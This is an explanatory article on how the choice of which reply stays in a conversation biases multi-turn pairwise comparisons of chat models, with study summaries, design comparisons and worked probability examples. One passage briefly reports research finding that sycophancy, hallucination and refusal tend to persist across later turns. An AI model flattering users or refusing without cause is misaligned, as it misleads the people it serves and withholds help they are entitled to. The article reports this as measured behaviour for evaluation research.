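# Path dependence in multi-turn comparisons of chat models

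## How chat models are compared, and why earlier turns matter

A chat model is a language model that answers a person's messages in a running conversation. Developers and researchers often compare two of them by sending both the same message and asking a person which reply is better. If the conversation continues, someone has to decide which of the two replies stays in it, and that choice can change which replies are compared next. This problem is called path dependence, because the result of a later comparison depends on which replies entered the conversation earlier.

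Suppose a user types "Write something for Dana's leaving party." Model A guesses and writes a two-minute speech full of retirement jokes. Model B asks whether this is for a speech or a card, and where Dana is going. If the speech stays in the conversation, the user's next message is a correction, perhaps "Shorter, and she isn't retiring, she's moving to the Oslo office." Both models then have to revise the speech, which model B did not write. If the question stays instead, the user answers, "A card from the whole team. She's moving to our Oslo office." Both models then write a card from a clear brief. With the same user and models, the next vote is on editing in the first case and drafting in the second, so a model that edits well but drafts badly could win after the speech and lose after the question.

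Earlier turns matter in practice because people often send more than one message. In the pilot data of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system through which users evaluate their own chats, 61.5% of conversations had at least one follow-up. The share was 80.0% for coding and debugging and 30.8% for brainstorming. Participants reported failures in 30.0% of the conversations with follow-ups and 12.0% of those without, so a comparison that stops after one reply misses many of the conversations in which users have problems.

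### Turns and the history

Here, a turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply, though some papers count each message as its own turn. The history is everything said in the conversation before the user's new message, and the model reads both as input. To produce the third reply, the software around the model sends it the first two turns, followed by the third message, as one text. The model then generates a continuation of that text. It draws its reply r from a probability distribution p(r | h, u), where h is the history and u is the user's new message. Changing h can change the distribution even when u stays the same.

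Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the standard interface to Claude models as "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the full history with every request. OpenAI describes its text generation requests in the same way, and tells developers who manage a conversation themselves to append the model's earlier output to the next input. Both companies also offer to store the conversation, which saves the developer some work. The earlier text is still input, however, and OpenAI charges for all of it again at each step of a stored chain.

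According to Anthropic's guide, the earlier replies in a request need not come from Claude, and a developer can write them by hand. The basic format labels them as the assistant's messages whoever wrote them. So when Dana's speech stays in the conversation, model B receives model A's speech where its own previous reply would normally be.

### Votes on replies and votes on conversations

In a blind pairwise vote, a person sees two replies without knowing which models wrote them and picks the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public version, a website where anyone can type a message and get replies from two anonymous models. The user can vote for either reply, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting if the first replies don't decide it. Most conversations had only one turn, and the average across the roughly 243,000 gathered by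 January 2024 was 1.3. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same grading scale, and picking the better of two replies doesn't require one. Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

Evaluators can vote after each reply or once at the end, and these are different measurements. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) ran both kinds with paid crowdworkers in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. For per-turn judgement, a worker chatted with what looked like one partner but was really two models. Both models replied to each of the worker's messages, the worker chose one reply, and the conversation continued from it. For per-conversation judgement, an evaluator looked at two complete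 conversations, each with a different model, and answered one question comparing them, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

Per-turn votes are finer-grained. They draw attention to small differences and let researchers track how the gap between two models changes as a conversation goes on. But some faults, such as a model repeating or contradicting itself, can't be assigned to a single reply, and Smith and colleagues argue that the quality of a conversation depends on more than the quality of each reply.

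A per-turn vote can miss the value of Model B's question to the user, because a clarifying question has little value until someone answers it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters who see only the conversation so far tend to prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant, and that models trained on such ratings learn not to ask. They therefore let the exchange run one turn further before judging it. Simulated users, each with a different intended meaning, answered the clarifying question, and the model replied again. The preference went to whichever opening reply led more of those users to the answer they expected. Ties went to the direct answer, to avoid rewarding needless questions.

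Training three base models on these later judgements, rather than on judgements of the opening reply alone, raised F1 (a measure of how well answers match the expected ones) by 4 to 5%. The next turn therefore contains information that the immediate vote lacks. It is less certain how often human raters prefer the guess, because the users in this experiment were simulated. If human raters do prefer it, a comparison that keeps the winning reply will tend to accumulate guesses in its conversation histories.

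### From votes to scores

To turn many pairwise votes into one strength score per model, most leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here βA and βB are the two models' strength scores, and σ converts the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If βA is 1.0 and βB is 0.6, A should win σ(0.4), or about 60%, of its votes against B. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions. The scores are estimated by maximum likelihood, choosing the values of β that make the observed votes as probable as possible.

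The formula treats every vote as a separate contest between two fixed strengths. It has no term for the turn at which the vote was cast, the conversation history before it, or which model wrote that history. A vote on two edits of model A's speech and a vote on two cards written from a clear brief therefore count as two trials of the same thing. Chiang and colleagues note that suitably robust standard errors give valid error estimates for the fitted scores in large samples, even when the formula is wrong. But the scores still summarise whatever mix of votes was collected, including the mix of histories behind them.

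Giving each model one fixed score is a strong assumption even without conversation histories. If model C has a strength of 0.1, the scores above imply that A beats C about 71% of the time, though nobody has compared the two. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checked such implications on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that they fail for closely related models. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, where their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the similarity of the two models' answers, which has nothing to do with earlier turns, but it shows that the odds between two models can depend on more than their two scores.

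### Path dependence

The term "path dependence" comes from the study of technology. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) recounts that it originally explained why the world is stuck with standards like the QWERTY keyboard, because small early choices set off feedback that reinforces them. The meaning here is narrower and doesn't require such reinforcement. If w(h) is the probability that A beats B when the history is h, the comparison is path-dependent when w has one value after the speech and another after the question, whether or not the difference grows later.

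The effect of earlier turns in a conversation is separate from the effect of game order on Elo, the chess rating system that Chatbot Arena first used. Online Elo adjusts two ratings after every game by K(S − E), where S is the actual result, E is the expected result and K is a constant that sets the size of the step. If two models start at 1400 with K = 32 and each wins once, model A finishes at about 1398.5 if it wins first and about 1401.5 if it loses first. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) reshuffled 1,000 fixed outcomes and found that the ratings were unstable when the models were nearly equal, but fairly steady once one of them won 60% of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *am-ELO* that a maximum-likelihood fit does not depend on the order of the votes. Chatbot Arena had already moved to Bradley–Terry by then. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, explained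 in a blog post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that it switched because most models stay the same, while chess players improve and decline.

Elo scores depend on the order in which votes are processed after they are collected, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same votes removes this effect. Path dependence arises earlier, during the voting, because a different reply in the conversation history would have led to different votes. Refitting cannot correct for this because those other votes were never cast.

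An earlier reply can influence a later vote in three ways: it becomes part of the model's input, the user reacts to it, and the judge remembers it.

The model reads earlier replies because of how the software works, but how much they affect it varies. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) tracked behaviours such as hallucination (stating invented facts), sycophancy and refusal in simulated conversations, and found that once one appears, it tends to persist in later turns. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) took real multi-turn conversations and cut down the history the models received. As judged by GPT-5, the models often did about as well with less history, partly because many follow-up messages contained enough instruction to be answered from scratch. In the conversation about Dana's party, "A card from the whole team" can nearly be understood by itself, while "Shorter, and she isn't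 retiring" makes no sense without the speech.

The two conversations about Dana first diverged because of the user's reaction. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) used chat logs to study grounding, the work two speakers do to make sure they understand each other. Language models were three times less likely than people to initiate a clarification, and early failures of grounding predicted later breakdowns. In the programming conversations studied in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), some dissatisfied users kept returning to the same starting point and rewording their request, then quit after repeated failures. Recoveries were rare. Quitting affects comparisons because users who leave never cast the later votes, and the conversations that reach a fifth turn are partly selected for having gone well.

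This evidence is observational, and a hard task could cause both the early and late failures. The same caution applies to the study by Zhu and colleagues, which followed 7,955 users across about 140,000 chat sessions. Wording that users tried early recurred 5 to 50 times more often later. The study looked only at each session's first message, so its result concerns habits that users carry from one chat to the next. Users may already have such habits before either model in a comparison replies.

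The judge's memory can affect ratings even when the models and the user behave identically. Someone who has just read a bad reply may judge the next one more harshly, or more forgivingly. Smith and colleagues compared workers' ratings of single replies with the overall rating the same workers gave at the end. Ratings of later replies tended to predict the overall rating better, which they interpreted as a possible recency bias. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) also found that later turns counted more toward the overall rating. There, the average of the turn ratings correlated reasonably well with the overall ratings of outside readers, but not with those of the participants, who could not reread the conversation and may have forgotten parts of it.

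*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn dialogue, takes the opposite view and cites work by Gooding and Grefenstette, according to which early turns have the outsized influence. The benchmark's own weighting hardly tests this, since every turn in a full ten-turn dialogue has the same weight, 0.10. All of these findings concern how people combine turns into a verdict on a whole conversation. They do not show whether a remembered reply also biases the next per-turn vote.

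An experiment can close some of these channels. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (forthcoming, 2027) took finished conversations, edited the model's earlier replies and replayed the user's messages exactly as recorded. The user could not react to the edits, and the final answer was scored automatically, so there was no judge who could remember earlier turns. Any effect of the edits therefore had to come through what the model read. A live conversation with a vote after every reply leaves all three channels open. If model A's lead grows by the fourth turn of such a conversation, we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the models, the user or the judge changed. Much also depends on the continuation rule, which determines which reply enters the history after each comparison.

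## Ways to run a multi-turn comparison

Researchers can compare two chat models over several turns in at least six ways. The designs differ in their continuation rule and in who judges what, so they also differ in their estimand, the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate. Two studies of the same models can therefore find different winners without either being wrong.

Some designs give the models different histories, so the win probability w(h) from the first section needs two arguments. We define w(hA, hB) as the probability that A's reply after hA beats B's reply after hB. When both models read the same history h, this is w(h, h), which equals w(h).

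### Shared threads

In a shared thread, both models answer from the same history. The user planning Dana's party sees the speech and the clarifying question side by side and picks one. If she picks the speech, the software adds it to the shared history and drops the question. She then sends a correction, both models revise the speech, and she votes again.

In the per-turn experiment by Smith and colleagues, every conversation opened with "Hi!" and ended once the worker and the chatbot had each spoken six times. The two replies appeared in random order, and the worker had to give a written reason for each choice. Workers could not call a tie, so there was always a winning reply to keep in the conversation. A study that allows ties needs a rule for them. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes one in which a new pair of models takes over after each vote. Both models receive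 the winning reply, but after a tie each receives the reply from its own side of the screen.

The user's message fits both models because she is replying to text that both have in their history. The estimand is the average of w(h, h) over the histories that earlier votes produced, and those histories depend on which two models are compared. If model C replaces model B, different replies win and later turns start from different histories, so A's records against B and C come from different kinds of conversation.

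The second design also uses a shared thread, but the user starts by talking only to model A, which writes the speech and then shortens it. When she types "Add a line about her terrible coffee", the software also sends the conversation to model B and shows her both replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) calls A the "in-flow" model and B the "out-of-flow" model. In Scale AI's version, the winning reply stays in the conversation, and if the replies tie, A's stays.

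Both models again read the same history, but A wrote every reply before the first comparison. The vote shows whether a reply from B would be an improvement at that point in A's conversation. That is useful to someone deciding whether to switch models halfway through a task, but the comparison is uneven. B has to continue a conversation in a style it might never use, though it might also fix something that A keeps missing. An even comparison needs conversations led by B too, or a term in the ranking formula that accounts for which model was already in use. Scale AI's formula includes such a term. Users on Scale AI's platform also choose which model to chat with, so the people who chat with A may be those whose tasks suit it.

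### Parallel threads

In parallel threads, the user types each message once and both models receive it, but each model keeps only its own replies in its history. After the first turn, model A's history contains the speech and model B's contains the question. The original Chatbot Arena software sent each follow-up to both models by adding the same text to two separate conversation records.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used parallel threads with 23,404 participants and 28 models. Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages before comparing the two models on four specific qualities and overall. The median conversation had six turns. Other studies let the user decide when to judge. *SWE-Arena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on software engineering, lets users vote at any time and change their vote after later turns,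 so that a good first reply doesn't decide the result.

A vote on the latest replies estimates the average of w(hA, hB), where both histories contain the same user messages. A vote at the end compares the two whole threads. In both cases the user writes her messages while looking at two conversations, which she wouldn't do when using one model.

### Separate conversations

The user can instead finish the job with model A, start again with model B, and compare the two afterwards. With A she corrects the speech, and with B she answers the question and gets a card. Each message goes only to the model it was meant for. The estimand is the probability that a whole conversation with A beats a whole conversation with B. This compares the models' own-path performance, meaning how well each does when all the earlier replies in its history are its own.

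Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran such a study in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, using two systems much like the models in Dana's case. The "Wayfinding AI" asked a clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies, while an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 8.0%. Each of 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both systems, in random order, spending at least three minutes with each system.

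People often answered the Wayfinding AI's questions, while with the baseline they more often asked it to elaborate or changed the topic. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the baseline. Participants preferred the Wayfinding AI for helpfulness and for fitting its answers to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The Wayfinding AI also had a different screen layout, with the current answer in its own column, so the study measured the combined effect of the model and the layout.

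When the same person has both conversations, the first can affect the second. A user who starts with model B learns that it matters whether Dana is retiring or moving, and may tell model A which it is right away. Random order spreads this effect over both models, but cancels it only if each model helps the other equally. In *StorySage* (2025), a study of a system that interviews people for their autobiographies, people who used the baseline and then StorySage rated StorySage as significantly more responsive, but a comparison between separate groups found no significant difference. The paper suggests that using the slower baseline first gave people something to compare StorySage with, but also warns of fatigue and a bias towards the second system.

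*ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) introduced a method in which outside evaluators compare finished conversations, which Smith and colleagues used for their per-conversation votes. Researchers can reuse old conversations when a new model arrives, though Smith and colleagues point out that a conversation may be harder to rate for someone who wasn't in it.

The outside judge also has to allow for any differences in what the two users asked for. *RankJudge* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, telling it that the user questions may differ and that it should assess the assistant's overall quality. That instruction is hard to follow fully if one user wanted a speech and the other a card.

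### Fixed history

In a fixed-history comparison, both models continue the same recorded conversation. For example, a researcher might take an old exchange in which a third model wrote Dana's speech and the user replied, "Shorter, and she isn't retiring". Both models write the next reply, and an evaluator compares the two. The conversation then either ends or moves on to the next recorded turn, regardless of what the models wrote.

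Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, compared chatbots this way, usually with three crowdworkers judging each pair of replies. Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues (2024), in *ComperDial*, took 15 recorded dialogues between people and had 97 dialogue systems and two human writers reply to seven turns of each, which produced 10,395 replies. They preferred recordings because the history of a live conversation differs from one evaluator to the next, so models are not compared under the same conditions. Their annotators also scored each system's seven replies together as a dialogue. But a system's earlier replies were never part of the history for its later ones, so its mistakes could not affect its later replies.

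The estimand is the average of w(h, h) over the recorded histories. It leaves out any effect a reply would have had on the user's next message, a limit that Li and colleagues acknowledge for their own replays. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a test of software that picks a model for each message, therefore uses live conversations with a simulated user as well as recorded ones.

A recording can also help the models. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that call software functions, puts the correct earlier replies in the history. The paper warns that these replies can inflate scores on later turns by showing models the expected style or which function calls depend on others. In Dana's case, two good jokes in the recorded speech would show a weak model what kind of joke to write.

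A fixed-history vote also mixes a model's general skill with its skill at using a conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) separates the two by comparing a model's replies in multi-turn conversations with its own replies to corresponding single messages. If the multi-turn replies win less than 50% of the time, the model does worse in conversation than its general ability would predict.

### Randomised sessions

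In the last design, the software picks a model at random before the user's first message, and that model handles the whole session, so nobody compares two replies. One user gets model A and corrects a speech, while another gets model B and answers a question. The researcher records an outcome for each session, such as whether the user kept the text, and compares the averages for the two models. If Y(A) is the outcome a session would have with model A and Y(B) is the outcome it would have with model B, the estimand is E[Y(A)] − E[Y(B)], the average change from using A instead of B for everyone.

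In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,298 people to one of three models or to a control group that used their usual sources. Each person read a medical scenario, named the conditions that might explain it, and chose a course of action. The researchers scored these answers against lists and decisions prepared by doctors. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

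Much of that loss happened in the exchange between the model and the user. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the needed information. Models also suggested correct conditions that users left out of their answers. Voting on replies would not have revealed this last failure, because the replies were fine.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly assigned sales assistants to visitors in online shops. The software chose the assistant from each visitor's identifier, so returning visitors got the same one again. Otherwise, habits learned with one model could carry over to the other. The assistants shared the same chat window, greeting and instructions, so a difference in sales between them could be attributed to the model. Arena also randomly assigns models by session in its ranking of AI agents.

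### The designs side by side

| Design | Who wrote the earlier replies | Same history for both? | Does the user's message fit both? | What the judge compares, and when | Estimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared thread, preferred reply kept | Whichever model won each vote | Yes | Yes | Two replies, after every turn | How often A's next reply beats B's in histories built by this pair's winners |
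| Shared thread, occasional rival | Mostly the model already in use | Yes | Yes | Two replies, at some turns | How often a rival's reply would beat the current model's at that point |
| Parallel threads | Each model wrote its own | No, only the user's messages match | Not always | Two threads, at the end or when the user chooses | How often A does better than B when both receive messages written with both threads in view |
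| Separate conversations | Each model wrote its own | No | Each message is for one model | Two whole conversations, afterwards | How often a whole conversation with A beats one with B |
| Fixed history | The people or models in the recording | Yes | Yes | Two replies to a recorded message | How often A's reply beats B's at the recorded points |
| Randomised sessions | The session's only model | No | Each message is for one model | No vote; one outcome per session | How much the average outcome changes if A replaces B in every session |

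### One follow-up for two conversations

In parallel threads, unlike the other designs, both models receive the same follow-up message even when it fits only one model's reply. Suppose Model A has written the speech and Model B has asked the question. The user notices the retirement jokes in the speech and types, "Shorter, and she isn't retiring, she's moving to the Oslo office." Model A can make both changes, but Model B has no draft to shorten. It learns where Dana is going, but not whether to write a speech or a card, so it has to guess or ask again. If it asks again, it will look slow next to Model A's revised speech.

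Having the user reply to model B instead causes fewer problems. If the user answers model B's question with "A card from the whole team. She's moving to our Oslo office", model A can drop the speech and write the card. In this example, the answer works as a reply to both models, but a correction of model A's guess would not work as a reply to model B's question.

The user has to decide which thread to write to, and that choice works like a hidden continuation rule. Each reply stays in its own thread's history, but only one gets a natural response. If users tend to respond to the reply they prefer, the follow-ups will suit whichever model leads early, and the comparison is path-dependent even though no reply was discarded.

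A careful user could write a message that fits both replies, such as "Make it a card from the whole team. She's moving to our Oslo office, not retiring." But this gives model A the answer to a question that only model B asked. If the user had been talking only to model A, they might have kept correcting the speech and never mentioned a card. Parallel threads can therefore hide the value of a clarifying question even when every message fits both conversations.

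Petrova and colleagues decided against letting the two conversations run independently. They argue that if one model gives a brief factual answer and the other a long tutorial, the user would naturally ask different follow-up questions, and the conversations would become too different to compare fairly. Instead, they use a single input box that sends each user message to both models. They describe this as testing models on "identical conversational contexts", but only the user's messages are identical. Sharing those messages makes the conversations look more alike, but the replies still differ, and when they invite different follow-ups, a single message can't be the natural follow-up to both.

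How much this matters probably depends on the task. In their data, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information, where a follow-up such as "Are there any side effects?" makes sense after most answers. Follow-ups to a draft or a piece of code more often refer to something specific in it.

One remedy is to give each model its own input box, so the user can correct the speech on the left and answer the question on the right. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, had people chat with two chatbots side by side and exchange at least two turns with each before rating which seemed more human. Separate boxes require twice the typing, and what the user learns from one model can still influence her message to the other. By the third turn, she may also be comparing a speech with a card. That matters less for judging which model seems more human than for judging which did the job better.

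Another remedy is to write neutral follow-ups in advance. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions of this kind. A scripted second message for Dana's party might be "Please mention that she's moving to Oslo." It makes some sense after either reply, and every model gets the same information. But scripting removes the user's reactions. The message was written before the models replied, so it neither corrects model A's jokes about retirement nor answers model B's question about a card.

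*BayesBench* (2026) takes scripting further in a test of how models update their judgement as a story unfolds. One version delivers the story in fixed pieces and puts the single word "Noted." wherever the model would have replied, so the next piece has no reply to clash with. This is a fixed-history test, because the history contains nothing the model wrote. In a live version, a simulated user reads the model's replies and steers towards the next fact. This lets the user react to the model, but the test then depends on how well the simulation imitates people.

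### Equal histories or own histories

The designs with equal histories give more precise votes. If both models revise the same speech after the same correction, a difference between the results can't come from one user having explained herself better. In statistical terms, if YA and YB are the scores of the two replies, then

Var(YA − YB) = Var(YA) + Var(YB) − 2 Cov(YA, YB).

A hard request lowers both models' scores and an easy one raises both, so scores from the same history tend to be positively correlated. Suppose each score has a variance of 1. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 1 if their correlation is 0.5, but 2 if they come from unrelated conversations, in which case a study needs twice as many pairs for the same precision. Lee and colleagues chose fixed histories for this reason, citing earlier work in which live conversations needed thousands of examples to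 reach statistical significance. Sayres and colleagues had the same person take the same request to both models, which recovers part of this advantage, although the histories can still differ.

Giving both models the same history hides the cumulative effect of each model's own replies. Suppose model A guesses whenever a request is vague, and the user has to correct each guess. In a session with A alone, she has to do this repeatedly. In a shared thread, a clarifying question from B may win the second vote, and A then gets a clear brief that it would never have obtained by itself. Repetition is also harder to notice when another model wrote half of the earlier replies. Lee and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.6 between ratings of single replies and ratings of whole conversations, so the two are related, but a study of replies can't replace a study of conversations.

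Letting each model continue its own conversation preserves these effects but adds a lot of noise. The user who talks to model B might remember the terrible coffee and spend three turns joking about it, for reasons unrelated to the model. A researcher can't simply fix this by keeping only conversations with matching topics or equal length, because the models cause some of the differences in topic and length. For example, people spent extra turns with the Wayfinding AI partly because they were answering its questions. With random assignment, the unrelated differences average out over many sessions, while those the models caused remain.

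## How the continuation rule changes the result: theory

In a shared thread, model A's score is the share of votes it wins. Those votes follow many different histories, so the score is a weighted average:

score = Σ d(h) · w(h), summed over all histories h.

As before, w(h) is A's chance of winning when the history is h. The new term, d(h), is the share of votes cast after history h, and it depends on the continuation rule.

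Suppose A wins 70% of second-turn votes after its own speech for Dana and 40% after B's clarifying question. If the continuation rule keeps the speech in 80% of conversations and B's question in the rest, A's second-turn score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. If the rule keeps the speech in only half of conversations, the score falls nine percentage points to 55%, though neither model has changed.

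In general, replacing d with d′ changes the score by Σ [d′(h) − d(h)] · w(h). This is zero if w(h) is the same for every history, so the rule matters only if the comparison is path-dependent. The change can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest w(h), multiplied by the share of votes whose history the new rule replaces. In Dana's case that limit is 30 points × 30%, or nine points, which equals the actual change.

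When people judge every reply, the conversation traditionally continues with the one they chose, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from people's preferences. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) warn that a model trained on another model's histories can do well in training but badly in conversations where it wrote the earlier replies itself. This mismatch is called covariate shift. A shared thread causes the same mismatch in evaluation, because it tests each model on histories that both models wrote.

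### A worked example with two kinds of history

Real histories differ in countless ways, but two kinds are enough to show the effect. Call a reply sound if it gets the facts of Dana's move right, and flawed if it has her retiring. A history is clean if its latest reply was sound, and flawed otherwise. The judge always prefers a sound reply to a flawed one and tosses a coin if both are sound or both are flawed. The preferred reply then enters the history. The models' chances of writing a sound reply are invented:

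| | After a clean history | After a flawed history |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |

After a clean history, only A is sound with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Both are sound with probability 0.63 and both flawed with probability 0.03, and A wins half of those ties, so w(clean) = 0.27 + 0.66/2 = 0.60. The same calculation gives w(flawed) = 0.42 + 0.46/2 = 0.65. More simply, if A is sound with probability a and B with probability b, A wins with probability ½ + ½(a − b).

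The next history is flawed only if both replies are flawed, since otherwise the judge keeps a sound one. That happens with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 after a clean history and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 after a flawed one. In the long run the share of flawed histories, f, settles at the value that reproduces itself:

f = 0.03(1 − f) + 0.28f, so f = 0.03/0.75 = 0.04.

A's score is therefore 0.96 × 0.60 + 0.04 × 0.65 = 0.602, or about 60%.

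If each model instead keeps its own replies, then for A, f = 0.1(1 − f) + 0.4f, which gives f = 0.1/0.7, or 14%. For B, f = 0.3(1 − f) + 0.7f, which gives f = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. A's replies are therefore sound 86% of the time and B's 50%. If the judge compares a reply from A's own conversation with one from B's, A wins with probability ½ + ½(0.857 − 0.5) = 0.679, or 68%.

The shared thread understates A's lead because it mostly helps B. B's replies are sound 68% of the time in the shared thread, 18 points more than on its own path, because B usually answers from a clean history that A helped to produce. A gains only three points. In the Bradley–Terry model, A's 60.2% win rate in the shared thread corresponds to a strength difference of 0.41, and its 67.9% win rate on separate paths corresponds to 0.75, so the measured gap is nearly twice as large on separate paths.

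Every shared history gives A between 60% and 65%, so no choice of the weights d gives 68%. A shared thread uses the same d for both models, but the own-path comparison needs separate weights for each. Glynn, Johari and Rasouli (2020), in *Adaptive Experimental Design with Temporal Interference*, set out the own-path calculation for any two systems that move among the same states. If π_A(h) is how often history h arises when A runs alone, and s_A(h) is A's chance of a sound reply there, A's own-path performance is Σ π_A(h) · s_A(h). B's is the same sum with π_B and s_B.

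Farias, Li and colleagues found the same error in ordinary tests on online marketplaces (*Markovian Interference in Experiments*, 2022). In their simplest case, a site with one rental home tests a change that makes visitors slightly more likely to book, and shows it to a random half of them. Each booking makes the home unavailable to the next visitor, whichever version that visitor sees. The test therefore averages over occupancy levels that neither version would produce if every visitor saw it, or, as Farias and colleagues put it, "the wrong measure over states". The resulting bias is roughly pλ/μ times the true effect, where pλ is the rate at which visitors book a vacant home and μ is the rate at which stays end. If the two rates are equal, the estimated gain is about twice the true gain.

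### When the other model wins

In the example above, A is better after both kinds of history, and both designs put it ahead. Suppose instead that A writes slightly better replies after a clean history but rarely notices an earlier mistake, while B nearly always recovers:

| | After a clean history | After a flawed history |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 20% |
| Model B | 85% | 80% |

The shortcut gives w(clean) = ½ + ½(0.90 − 0.85) = 0.525 and w(flawed) = ½ + ½(0.20 − 0.80) = 0.20. Both replies are flawed with probability 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 after a clean history and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 after a flawed one. The share of flawed histories is therefore 0.015/(1 − 0.16 + 0.015) = 0.0175, and A's score is 0.9825 × 0.525 + 0.0175 × 0.20 = 0.519, or about 52% of the votes.

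When each model follows its own path, A's share of flawed replies is 0.1/(1 − 0.8 + 0.1) = 0.333, and B's is 0.15/(1 − 0.2 + 0.15) = 0.158. A's replies are therefore sound 67% of the time and B's 84%, so A wins with probability ½ + ½(0.667 − 0.842) = 0.412. A user with a single model would be better off with B, but A ranks first in the shared thread. The shared thread seldom tests how well a model recovers from a flawed reply, because fewer than 2% of its votes follow a flawed history.

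Other rules give other scores with the same models:

| Reply that enters the history | A better after both kinds: histories flawed | A better after both kinds: A wins | A better only after clean: histories flawed | A better only after clean: A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred one | 4.0% | 60.2% | 1.8% | 51.9% |
| Either, by coin toss | 30.8% | 61.5% | 20.0% | 46.0% |
| Always A's | 14.3% | 60.7% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
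| Always B's | 50.0% | 62.5% | 15.8% | 47.4% |
| Each model keeps its own | A 14.3%, B 50.0% | 67.9% | A 33.3%, B 15.8% | 41.2% |

When A is better after both kinds of history, the four shared rules give results within about two points of each other, even though the share of flawed histories ranges from 4% to 50%. When A is better only after clean histories, it wins only if the conversation continues from the preferred reply.

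Johari, Li and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for marketplace tests in *When Does Interference Matter?*. They call a change sign-consistent if it moves customers' booking probability in the same direction whatever the inventory. For such changes, the uncorrected test raises false alarms at the intended rate, and in large systems it detects real differences more often than a test with the bias removed. If the direction varies with the inventory, the uncorrected test can be arbitrarily worse than the corrected one.

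Their proofs concern rentals, but a similar rule holds in the two-state example. A model that is sound with probability c after a clean history and r after a flawed one is sound r/(1 − c + r) of the time on its own path. This share rises with both c and r, so a model that is better after both kinds of history leads in both designs. The shared thread can still overstate or understate the lead, which matters if the better model also costs more.

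How often real models cross over like this is an empirical question. Li and colleagues found that the same kind of edit to earlier replies helped some conversations and harmed others. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that two models swapped places between a well-written history and a degraded one, though by at most 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

### What the figures depend on

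The reversal depends partly on the models making mistakes independently. If they instead fail on the same requests as often as their failure rates allow, both replies are flawed 10% of the time after a clean history and 20% after a flawed one, which raises the share of flawed histories to 11%. A's score falls to 49%, and B narrowly wins in the shared thread too. A stays ahead only while fewer than 7.7% of histories are flawed. Two models trained on similar data may well share many mistakes, so a reversal is less likely for them than the calculation assuming independence suggests.

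The long-run figures also overstate the effect in short conversations. Starting from a clean history, A's own-path replies are sound 90%, 83% and 78% of the time on the first three turns, while B's stay between 84% and 85%. B is slightly ahead by the second turn, where A wins 49.4% of comparisons. Averaged over a two-turn conversation, A still leads with 50.9%. Most Chatbot Arena conversations in the data described earlier had only one turn, so the continuation rule has no effect on them.

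The example also assumes that only the latest reply matters and that it makes no difference which model wrote it. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models' results shifted when another model had written the earlier turns, which gives reason to doubt the second assumption. A fuller calculation would need more states, such as "flawed, written by A", and would have to let the user's next message vary with the reply. The formula would stay the same, but a study would need enough votes after each kind of history to estimate w.

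### The better of two replies

Keeping the preferred reply produces a shared history that is flawed less often than the history either model would produce alone. The shared history becomes flawed only when both replies are flawed, which can't happen more often than either model fails on its own. If the models' mistakes are independent, it happens much less often, which is why the first pair's shared history is flawed 4% of the time, compared with 14% for A alone and 50% for B alone.

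This puts the weak model on a better path, but it can also help a strong model that recovers badly from mistakes, such as A in the reversal. A's replies are sound 89% of the time in the shared thread and 67% on its own path. So the bias favours whichever model gains more from having its mistakes removed, which isn't always the weaker one.

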